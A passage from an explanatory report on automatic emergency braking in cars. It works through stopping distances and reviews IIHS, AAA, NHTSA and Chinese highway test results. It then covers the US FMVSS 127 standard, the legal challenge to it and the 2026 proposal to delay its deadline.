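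27.8 × 0.5 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 8.8) ≈ 14 + 44 = 58 m

From 90 mph, the car needs 112 m to stop. The last two columns of the table below describe a stopped car 1.8 m wide at that distance, assuming the 2,000-pixel focal length and 4-degree radar beam from earlier examples.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to collision at that distance | Width of the stopped car in the image | Width of the radar beam |
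|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 13 m | 1.1 s | 280 pixels | 0.9 m |
| 43 mph | 31 m | 1.6 s | 116 pixels | 2.2 m |
| 62 mph | 58 m | 2.1 s | 62 pixels | 4.0 m |
| 90 mph | 112 m | 2.8 s | 32 pixels | 7.8 m |

At 25 mph, the software can wait to brake until the stopped car fills much of the camera image and is wider than the radar beam. At 62 mph, it has to brake while the beam is still wider than a 12-foot lane to avoid a collision, so echoes from the shoulder can blend with those from the car. If the software needs another second to confirm the obstacle, it has to detect the car from 86 m away at 62 mph, or from 152 m away at 90 mph.

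Some systems on sale have little range to spare. *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses* (Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues, 2026), a report for NHTSA, quotes the manual of the 2024 Cadillac Lyriq, which gives a range of about 110 m for collision warning but only about 60 m for emergency braking. At 62 mph, 60 m is just enough to stop. At 90 mph, a car whose half-second delay began 60 m from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 68 mph.

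These distances apply to stationary obstacles. If the vehicle ahead is moving at a constant speed, v is the closing speed, so a car travelling at 62 mph behind one at 37 mph has to slow by only 25 mph and needs a gap of 13 m. AEB can therefore work well in fast-moving traffic and still fail to stop for a parked car on the same road.

### Why a driver can steer away later than AEB can brake

A car that is about to hit a stopped vehicle squarely has to move about 2 m sideways to miss it. With firm steering that produces a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², this takes

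√(2 × 2 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.9 s

whatever the car's speed. Braking has to start v ÷ (2a) before the collision, which is 0.6 seconds at 25 mph, 1.6 seconds at 62 mph and 2.3 seconds at 90 mph. (Both figures leave out the initial delay.) The two times are equal at about 35 mph. Below that speed, a driver runs out of time to steer before running out of time to brake. Above it, steering remains possible for longer.

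Automatic emergency braking (AEB) carries less risk of a false alarm at city speeds. At 25 mph, a car can still brake in time after it is too late for the driver to steer clear, so AEB can wait until a collision is almost certain without braking. At 62 mph, it has to start braking about 0.7 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer clear. Many drivers change lanes late to pass a slower vehicle, and for them hard braking at that point would be a false alarm. But if AEB waited until the driver could no longer steer clear, the car would hit a stopped vehicle at about 41 mph, even if the brakes reached full force instantly.

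The calculation makes steering look somewhat better than it is, because a swerve at 90 mph can end in a spin and the next lane may be occupied. A few cars can steer around an obstacle automatically. In its tests, IIHS gives full credit for this if the car ends up in an empty travel lane, and no credit if it heads for an occupied lane or off the road.

### IIHS tests from 2013 to 2026

From 2013 to 2022, IIHS tested AEB by driving cars at 12 and 25 mph towards a stationary target that looked like a car. By the end, every vehicle it tested earned the top rating, "superior". According to IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025), the two speeds represented less than 3% of the police-reported rear-end crashes in which AEB might help. AEB was preventing a far larger share of these crashes, so many systems evidently worked at higher speeds too, but the ratings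 could not show which ones.

All five cars in the IIHS and Transport Canada tests described earlier had the "superior" rating. The test runs were at 31, 37 and 43 mph towards 19 stationary vehicles and targets, some foam and some real. *The effectiveness of forward collision warning systems* (Kidd, Anctil and Charlebois, 2024) reports that the cars warned less often and later for large vehicles and motorcycles than for a car target.

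Kidd told IIHS that the dimensions of very large vehicles "appear to confuse the systems' algorithms". The study did not examine the software, so this explanation is an informed guess. The study also measured only warnings. AEB usually needs more evidence than a warning does, so the cars might have braked even less often than they warned.

IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024 at the same three speeds. It uses foam car and motorcycle targets, placed in the center of the lane or to one side, and a real semitrailer. Cars earn up to 36 points for slowing down and up to 18 for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before impact. At 43 mph, a warning that just meets this standard gives the driver about one second to react and still stop.

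A vehicle needs 37 of the 54 points for an "acceptable" rating and 49 for "good". A vehicle that earned every point for the car target and the trailer but none for the motorcycle would score 30 and be rated only "marginal". The table shows how vehicles have done.

| Results published | Vehicles | Good or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | First 10 small SUVs | 3 |
| February 2025 | 30 cars, SUVs and pickups | 22 |
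| March 2026 | 85 from model year 2025 | Over 70% |
| March 2026 | Model year 2026, tested so far | Over 77% |
| October 2026 | 11 cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups | 2 |

Of the first ten vehicles, only the Subaru Forester earned a "good" rating. It never hit the car target, and it hit the motorcycle only in the 43 mph tests, after slowing by an average of 30 mph. The Chevrolet Equinox, rated "poor", barely slowed for the motorcycle. IIHS noted that even vehicles rated "marginal" performed better than the old test required for its highest rating.

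Motorcycles remained the main problem in IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). Every vehicle rated "acceptable" hit the motorcycle in the 43 mph test, some while still going more than 25 mph. Every vehicle rated "poor" hit it even in the 31 mph test, although most warned the driver in time when tested with the car and the trailer.

IIHS (2026) gave carmakers a further incentive by requiring a "good" or "acceptable" result for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+. In September, IIHS (2026) listed the 2026–27 Tesla Model Y among the winners, so the car must have earned at least 7 points in the motorcycle runs, including at least one for braking.

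Each batch contained different vehicles, so the rise from three in ten to more than three in four overstates the improvement if the first ten SUVs were unusually weak. The Hyundai Tucson, which allows a direct comparison, went from "marginal" in 2024 to qualifying for the top award by March 2026. It is also one of the two models that Hyundai recalled in May 2026 because emergency braking could start too early. IIHS does not deduct points for braking without a hazard, so a carmaker can raise its score by improving the sensing or just by lowering the braking threshold.

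Progress has been slower in work vehicles. IIHS (2026) ran the same test on cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups. Two of the vans had no AEB, and several of the other vehicles neither warned the driver nor slowed in most of the motorcycle runs.

### AAA's tests at 45 and 55 mph

AAA has tested AEB at higher speeds than IIHS uses. Its *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024) compared three 2024 models with 2017 or 2018 versions of the same models. At 12, 25 and 35 mph, the new cars avoided a stationary foam car in all 45 runs and the old ones in 23. AAA then did faster runs with four of the six cars.

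| Car | 45 mph | 55 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Jeep Grand Cherokee | Hit the target in all 5 runs, at under 5 mph | Not tested |
| 2024 Nissan Rogue | Stopped in all 5 runs, twice with about 2 inches to spare | No warning or braking in 2 runs |
| 2018 Subaru Outback | Stopped in all 5 runs | Hit the target at 15 mph in one run; driver abandoned 4 |
| 2024 Subaru Outback | Stopped in all 5 runs | Hit the target in all 5 runs, at 8–29 mph |

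The Rogue stopped every time at the lower speed but did not respond at all when tested 10 mph faster. Stopping distance alone cannot explain this, because a car that detects an obstacle too late to stop should still warn or slow down. A speed-dependent software rule is a more likely cause, perhaps one that excludes stationary vehicles, but AAA did not establish the reason.

The 2024 Outback failed differently. In its two best runs at 55 mph, it detected the target early enough to stop but did not brake hard enough. It began braking more than 60 m away, and braking at 0.9 g would have stopped it in about 40 m. But its deceleration averaged only about 0.5 g, and it hit the target at 8 and 12 mph. At that rate, stopping from 55 mph takes about 66 m. The car had braked about as gently from 45 mph, where it had enough room to stop. In the other three runs at 55 mph, it began braking between 28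 and 46 m away, and two of those starts were too late for a full stop even at 0.9 g.

The older Outback's abandoned runs support the calculation about steering. In three of them, the car warned the driver only about 80 feet (24 m) from the target, one second before impact. Stopping would have taken 34 m even with instant braking at 0.9 g, but the test driver swerved clear each time. The driver knew the target was there and had empty track beside it, so an ordinary driver on a busy highway would do much worse.

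Three models are too few to represent the whole market, but the tested speeds are relevant because Americans drive most of their miles at over 35 mph, according to federal data cited by AAA (2024).

### A Chinese test of highway hazards in 2025

The US tests measured AEB and warnings while a person drove. In July 2025, the Chinese car-media outlet Dongchedi instead tested Level 2 systems. It closed a stretch of real highway and ran 36 cars through staged hazards with other vehicles driving nearby. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes six scenarios:

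- The car ahead changes lane suddenly and reveals a stopped car, while traffic blocks the lane to the left.
- Temporary roadworks close the lane with little advance warning.
- At night, roadworks force the car to merge, and a parked truck juts into the open lane.
- At night, an unlit car stands across two lanes, as if it had just crashed.
- A car joins from a ramp and cuts across into the left lane.
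- A boar runs across the road.

The first scenario resembles Euro NCAP's cut-out trials but leaves less room to escape. Bridging News reports that most cars failed or did poorly in every scenario, and 15 models passed none. A Tesla Model 3 and a Model X each passed five. The Model X was the only car to avoid the boar, but it drove into a clearly marked construction zone that the Model 3 handled.

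Many cars swerved before they braked. At highway speed, steering can avoid a collision from a shorter distance than braking can, but only if there is space to move into. These cars moved towards occupied lanes, turned back and then had too little distance left to stop. In the first scenario, a Xiaomi SU7 signalled that AEB was active, briefly stopped slowing, braked again and hit the stopped car. A Leapmotor C10 drove into the back of the truck at night despite having lidar.

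Critics complained that Dongchedi had controlled conditions poorly, and some alleged that people had interfered with cars or blocked their sensors. The state broadcaster CCTV first described the test as a joint project, then removed that description from its post. Dongchedi replied that it had used the same conditions for every car and that the results applied only to the scenarios tested, not to a system's overall ability.

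A more basic weakness is that each car attempted each scenario only once. A car with a 50% chance of passing each scenario would pass at least five of six about 11% of the time, so about four of 36 such cars would do so by luck. The Model X's record is harder to attribute to luck, because it also passed eight of nine city scenarios in the same series. A car with the same 50% odds would pass 13 or more of 15 less than 0.5% of the time.

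Results were inconsistent within brands. Aito's most advanced model, the M9, hit the truck that the cheaper M7 avoided. This could reflect differences between the cars or chance, since each car faced the truck only once. Some cars missed scenarios because they were damaged, or because Dongchedi entered only each brand's best car in the hardest ones. The "216 crashes" in the headline is the maximum number of runs (36 cars times six scenarios), not a count of collisions.

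Elon Musk said Tesla had ranked first without access to Chinese training data. If so, its software handled unfamiliar roads better than rivals trained on local ones, which is modest evidence that driving skills learned in one country carry over to another. Lu Guangquan, a traffic-safety specialist whom Dongchedi interviewed, was less hopeful about such rare situations: "You won't find them in any training dataset." He argued that software built on explicit rules would be a stronger safeguard because engineers could find and correct a faulty rule. Explicit rules do let engineers find faults, but explicit limits also kept AEB from braking in the fatal Xiaomi crash in Anhui.

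### NHTSA's tests with motorcycle targets

For NHTSA's January 2026 report, Forkenbrock and colleagues tested the automatic emergency braking (AEB) of four cars against foam motorcycles in daylight. A person drove with cruise control off and released the accelerator when the car gave a warning. The table gives results for a stationary motorcycle.

| Car | Avoided the motorcycle | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
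| 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid | In every run up to 43 mph | In some runs at 50 mph, at 1–20 mph |
| 2024 Subaru Crosstrek | In every run from 12 to 37 mph | In nearly all runs at 43 mph, at 3–11 mph |
| 2024 Cadillac Lyriq | In most runs up to 50 mph | In occasional runs, at up to 18 mph |
| 2024 Tesla Model 3 | In every run at 6 and 12 mph | In most runs at 19 and 25 mph, at 1–10 mph |

The other three cars avoided a motorcycle moving at 12 mph in every run, even when they approached at 50 mph. The Tesla avoided it only at approach speeds up to 37 mph. At 37 mph, the Tesla was closing on the motorcycle at 25 mph, but it failed to avoid a stationary motorcycle at that same closing speed. The Tesla had no radar, so a missing Doppler shift cannot explain why it did worse with the stationary motorcycle. Its camera software may require more evidence before braking for something that is not moving.

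The Model 3's poor result is consistent with Tesla's success in China because NHTSA measured only last-moment braking, whereas the Chinese test used the whole driver-assistance system, which can slow early and steer. The Model 3 had software from 2024, so its result may not apply to the Model Y that later won the IIHS award. NHTSA ran most test conditions only two or three times and cautions against using this research to judge the safety of particular models.

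### What foam targets and staged runs leave out

Foam targets let testers measure braking until impact without wrecking the car, but they only approximate what a camera and radar detect on a real road. They approximate cars well. Kidd and colleagues found that warnings for a real BMW SUV and a Ford pickup were equivalent to those for the standard foam car, meaning the share of runs with a warning differed by no more than 20 percentage points and the timing by no more than 0.23 seconds. IIHS and Transport Canada also got matching results when they tested the same targets separately.

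However, targets from different makers were not always equivalent. In NHTSA's tests, the Model 3 avoided one make of foam bicycle in the center of its path in every run up to 25 mph, but hit another make in two of three runs at 12 mph. The car might respond to a real bicycle as it did to either target, or differently from both. Turning wheels add small Doppler shifts, which radar software can use to identify a two-wheeler. The targets imitate these shifts, but the researchers did not check how accurately. One of the motorcycle targets kept its simulated wheels turning at a constant speed even as it braked to a stop.

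Using real trailers avoids this problem, but testers cannot let a car hit one. In IIHS's trailer runs, the driver steers away after the warning or, if none comes, 1.75 seconds before the car would hit the trailer. At 43 mph, the car is then 34 m away. The test therefore doesn't measure whether AEB would have braked for a trailer, the type of vehicle that makes high-speed crashes especially deadly.

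Test tracks also remove much of what makes detection difficult. IIHS uses a straight, flat, dry road in daylight, with the sun well above the horizon and nothing within 3 m of the car's path. NHTSA excluded overhead signs and bridges. The target is in plain view throughout the approach, so a car can earn a "good" rating without having to detect a dark vehicle beside a guard rail or one revealed by a lane change. New tires and warm brakes also help the car stop. On a wet road that allowed only 0.6 g of deceleration, stopping from 62 mph would take about 79 m instead of 58 m.

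Testers stop increasing the speed once a car does badly. IIHS ends braking runs if the car slows by less than 39 km/h (24 mph) on average, and NHTSA limited further runs after collisions to protect its equipment. As a result, the cars most likely to fail at highway speed have the fewest published results at that speed.

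## The 2024 US emergency-braking standard and the 2026 proposal to delay it

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) and forward collision warning in all new US cars, SUVs, vans and pickups up to 10,000 pounds. Congress had ordered such a rule in 2021. Among other requirements, a car traveling at 50 mph will have to stop without hitting a stationary car ahead, even if the driver doesn't brake. Carmakers challenged the standard in court, and in November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

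### Tests with a vehicle ahead

The table follows eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the current text of the rule. NHTSA can test at any speed within each range, and a vehicle fails if it makes any contact with the target.

| Vehicle ahead | Speed of the car under test | Does the test driver brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h (6–50 mph) | No |
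| Stopped | 70–100 km/h (43–62 mph) | Yes |
| Moving at 20 km/h (12 mph) | 40–80 km/h (25–50 mph) | No |
| Moving at 20 km/h (12 mph) | 70–100 km/h (43–62 mph) | Yes |
| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g, from 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h (31 or 50 mph), the same as the vehicle ahead | Tested both ways |

Summaries often leave out the last column. IIHS describes the rule as requiring systems that prevent crashes with other vehicles at up to 62 mph, and so do Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's review. But in every test above 50 mph, the driver brakes too. The brake pedal goes down about one second after the warning, far enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) without any help from AEB. From 62 mph, that braking alone would take

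27.8² ÷ (2 × 3.9) ≈ 99 m

plus 28 m in the second before the pedal moves. If AEB raises the deceleration to 0.9 g as soon as the driver brakes, the total falls from 127 m to about 72 m.

NHTSA had a good technical reason to treat the highest speeds differently. At 62 mph, AEB acting alone would have to start braking about 0.7 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer clear, compared with 0.4 seconds at 50 mph. A driver who is already braking has probably seen a hazard, so AEB can add braking force with less risk of a false alarm.

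The test with a braking vehicle ahead is also hard because the gap is short. At 50 mph, 12 m is only half a second of travel. If the vehicle ahead immediately brakes at 0.5 g, the car behind must reach 0.9 g within about 1.5 seconds to avoid hitting it.

AEB must also work at speeds up to 90 mph, but the rule sets no minimum performance above the test speeds. A car that slowed only from 71 to 60 mph before hitting a stopped vehicle could probably comply. Carmakers asked for definitions of "operate" and "imminent", which would have made the requirement more precise, but NHTSA (2024) refused.

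NHTSA can run the tests with adaptive cruise control on or off, so a car whose cruise control does not brake for stopped vehicles will need automatic emergency braking that does.

### Tests with pedestrians and tests for false braking

The rule's pedestrian tests all require the car to avoid contact without any braking by the driver.

| Pedestrian | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, in line with the middle of the car | 10–60 km/h (6–37 mph) | Day and night |
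| Adult crossing from the right, nearer the car's edge | 10–60 km/h (6–37 mph) | Day |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h (6–37 mph) | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h (6–31 mph) | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h (6–34 mph) | Day and night |
| Adult walking away in the car's path | 10–65 km/h (6–40 mph) | Day and night |

At night, NHTSA tests the car separately with low beams and high beams. According to NHTSA, 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

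Two further tests check for false braking at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate 25 mm thick, the kind used to cover holes in the road during construction. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. In both, AEB must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver.

These tests can show whether a car brakes for steel plates or parked cars, but they provide almost no information about its overall rate of false alarms. Each approach lasts five seconds, so a car that makes ten decisions a second makes only 50 per run. If it wrongly braked in one of every million decisions, it would do so about 14 times a year, but the chance of this happening in any one run would be only 0.005%, unless the plate or the parked cars triggered it.

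The rule also bans off switches for AEB, with exceptions such as police vehicles. Carmakers can still let AEB switch off as a side effect of another setting, such as a towing mode. The 2022 Ford Mach-E would not comply because it let drivers turn AEB off. The ban makes the weakness of the false-braking tests more serious, because drivers will no longer be able to turn off a system that brakes too readily.

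### Crash types outside the tests

Most of the crashes described in earlier sections differ from anything in the standard's tests.

| Crash | Nearest test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Car stopped on an interstate at night, Philadelphia | Stopped car | The test is in daylight and at no more than 62 mph |
| Crossing trailer, Williston | None | The vehicle ahead must be in the same lane and facing the same way |
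| Fire truck revealed by a lane change, Culver City | Stopped car | Nothing hides the test car, which stands straight in the lane |
| Overturned truck or roadwork barrier | None | The only targets are upright cars and pedestrians |
| Steel ramp on a freeway | Flat steel plate | The car must not brake for the plate |
| Motorcycle at night, Draper | None | There is no motorcycle target |

The plate is thin enough to drive over, so a car should not brake for it. But the rule has no test with debris that would damage the car, so a system that ignored all low steel objects would pass.

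The lack of night tests with vehicles is a larger gap. When it issued the rule, NHTSA reported that 43% of fatal rear-end crashes by light vehicles in 2019 happened in the dark. The requirement for AEB to work at up to 90 mph appears to apply at night too, because the rule's general conditions include darkness. Ford did not expect the Mach-E's AEB to brake for stationary vehicles in those conditions, so it might not meet the requirement, but none of the tests would reveal this.

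Speed is a similar problem. About 68% of those fatal crashes were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, and 38% were on roads with limits of 65 mph or more. Some of the cars must have been going slower than the limit, for example in a traffic jam, but many were probably going faster than 50 mph, the highest speed at which the standard requires AEB to prevent a collision by itself.

The standard's test track, like others, leaves out most highway clutter. It has no overhead signs or bridges, and nothing except the targets stands within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path.

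The standard could still help prevent some types of crash that it doesn't test. Software that recognises a car early enough to stop from 50 mph may also recognise a diagonal fire truck sooner than older software did. The Tesla in the Culver City crash was travelling at only 31 mph, in daylight. The benefit is likely to be smaller for motorcycles. In IIHS tests, even cars with good AEB for other vehicles have often hit them.

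Autotalks, which makes chips that let vehicles exchange radio messages, petitioned NHTSA to include that technology in the standard, but NHTSA denied the petition in November 2024.

### The voluntary commitment and foreign rules

US carmakers already fit AEB to nearly all new vehicles under a pledge that 20 of them made in 2016. IIHS announced on December 2, 2026, that Stellantis had completed the pledge's last stage, which covers vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds. The pledge calls for AEB on 95% of each company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds but sets no separate target for those over 8,500 pounds, so a company could meet it while leaving many of its large vans and pickups without AEB.

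A system that slows a car from 25 to 15 mph before it hits a stationary target satisfies the pledge. Under FMVSS 127, the same car would have to stop from 50 mph without contact. NHTSA cited this difference as a reason to regulate. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had AEB, but only about 65% of new vehicles passed the tests with a vehicle ahead in NHTSA's consumer rating programme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP).

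FMVSS 127 is also stricter than UN Regulation 152, its counterpart in Europe and elsewhere. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists the US standard's higher speeds and ban on any contact as the main differences. China's new standard for Level 2 systems has a broader scope, and its draft includes a roadwork test that has no equivalent in FMVSS 127.

### Lives saved and costs

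NHTSA estimates that each year the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries. The agency puts the annual cost at $354 million, of which $282 million is for better software and $72 million is for adding radar to the 5% of vehicles that would need a second sensor. If carmakers sell 15.5 million vehicles a year, that averages about $23 per vehicle.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' association, argues that NHTSA underestimated the cost. It may have, since its 2023 proposal assumed that no vehicle would need new hardware. But NHTSA values the benefits at $6.2 billion or $7.6 billion, depending on the discount rate. Even with the lower figure, costs would have to be about 17 times NHTSA's estimate to cancel the benefits. A stronger objection is that the estimate covers only software and hardware, and leaves out any crashes that more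 frequent false braking might cause.

### Whether carmakers can meet the standard

The Alliance, Toyota and Volkswagen petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule in 2024. They argued mainly that the ban on contact is impractical. In NHTSA's tests of 2023 models, only one vehicle avoided hitting the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and it still failed some runs in the hardest condition.

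NHTSA replied that the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology. The successful vehicle cost less than the market average, and its maker had not designed it for the new tests. NHTSA also pointed to IIHS's tests, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run at 43 mph rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in model year 2024. These results make the standard look achievable at moderate speeds, but the Alliance was right that IIHS had not tested above 43 mph.

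Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h (6.2 mph). A car braking at 0.9 g needs 0.44 m to lose its last 10 km/h. At 50 mph it covers that distance in 0.02 seconds, so the change would have let AEB start braking only that much later.

The normal variation between runs is much larger. The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three vehicles at speeds of 10 to 25 mph, in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If the variation were the same at 50 mph, a car that usually stopped just short of the target would sometimes hit it at about 17 mph. Engineers would have to make AEB brake earlier to allow for this, with or without the 10 km/h tolerance, and earlier braking tends to cause more false alarms.

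Another request was to allow repeated attempts, with a pass requiring, for example, five successful runs out of seven. The table shows how much that would change the outcome if each run is independent.

| Chance of avoiding the target in one run | Chance of passing all seven runs | Chance of passing at least five of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 99.6% |
| 80% | 21% | 85% |

Carmakers worry about a rule that allows no failures because a car that succeeds 95% of the time will often fail it. But a car that hits a stopped vehicle one time in five would usually pass under the five-in-seven rule. NHTSA rejected both requests, along with a request for a manual off switch.

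The November 2024 amendments therefore changed little. They clarified the rules for warning sounds and symbols, corrected a hidden-pedestrian test that was too strict for very narrow vehicles, and removed the word "imminent" from the performance test for vehicles ahead. Harris and colleagues report that the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the decision "disastrous" and said the rule would frustrate drivers, raise prices and do little for safety.

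The complaint about frustrated drivers deserves more weight than the complaint about safety. Existing automatic emergency braking (AEB) has roughly halved front-to-rear crashes, so a rule that makes it work at higher speeds should prevent more of them. It is much less certain how often the improved systems would brake unnecessarily.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

On January 17, 2025, the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the standard. Three days later, the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA (2025) delayed the November amendments until March 20 but left the 2029 deadline in place. At the end of February, the court suspended the case so that the government could review the rule. The government had requested the suspension, and the Alliance did not oppose it. In March 2026, the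 government told the court that it was preparing to propose giving carmakers two more years to meet the hardest requirements.

NHTSA had also given carmakers more time on its consumer ratings program, NCAP. It had planned to start recommending four more driver-assistance technologies in model year 2026, but in September 2025 it postponed this to model year 2027, partly because of industry concerns (NHTSA, 2025).

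NHTSA published its proposal on the braking standard on November 24, 2026, under docket NHTSA-2026-2476. The proposal would move the main deadline to September 1, 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. It would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a way to check that automatic emergency braking detects its own malfunctions. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison: "The technology has not progressed as much as expected."

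The announcement bases this on preliminary NCAP tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It gives no speeds, pass rates or number of vehicles, so it does not show whether the cars barely touched the targets or failed to brake at all. If the low-light tests resembled those in the standard, they involved pedestrians, because the standard tests braking for other vehicles only in daylight.

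Two 2024 models did badly in AAA's tests at 55 mph, so poor results at high speed would be no surprise. However, 2025 models are a weak guide to what carmakers can achieve by 2029. Engineers had probably settled most of those designs before NHTSA issued the standard, and the companies had little reason to meet it four years early. The results are relevant to the deadline because they show how much work remains, but they do not show how quickly carmakers could do it.

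Safety groups oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls it unnecessary because carmakers already had more than five years to comply and 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The 90% figure is weak support, since it can include cars whose AEB works only at low speed. The group also finds it inconsistent for the government to speed up the deployment of driverless cars, which brake automatically, while giving carmakers longer to improve AEB. However, many driverless cars carry lidar and other expensive sensors that ordinary cars lack, which limits the comparison.

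NHTSA estimates that the standard would save 362 lives over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles, so a delay that exempts two more years of production could lead to about 720 additional deaths over the life of those vehicles. The actual number should be smaller, because many models will probably meet the standard before they have to. A delay would also prevent some harm if rushed systems caused more false braking, and NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking and its risks.

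A phased deadline would fit the stated evidence better than postponing every requirement. In 2023, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers an extra year for the hardest pedestrian tests, but it dropped the extra year from the final rule because it thought five years was enough for all the tests. It could now keep the 2029 deadline for daylight tests at moderate speeds and allow until 2031 for the fastest tests and those in the dark. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline remains law unless NHTSA adopts the change.
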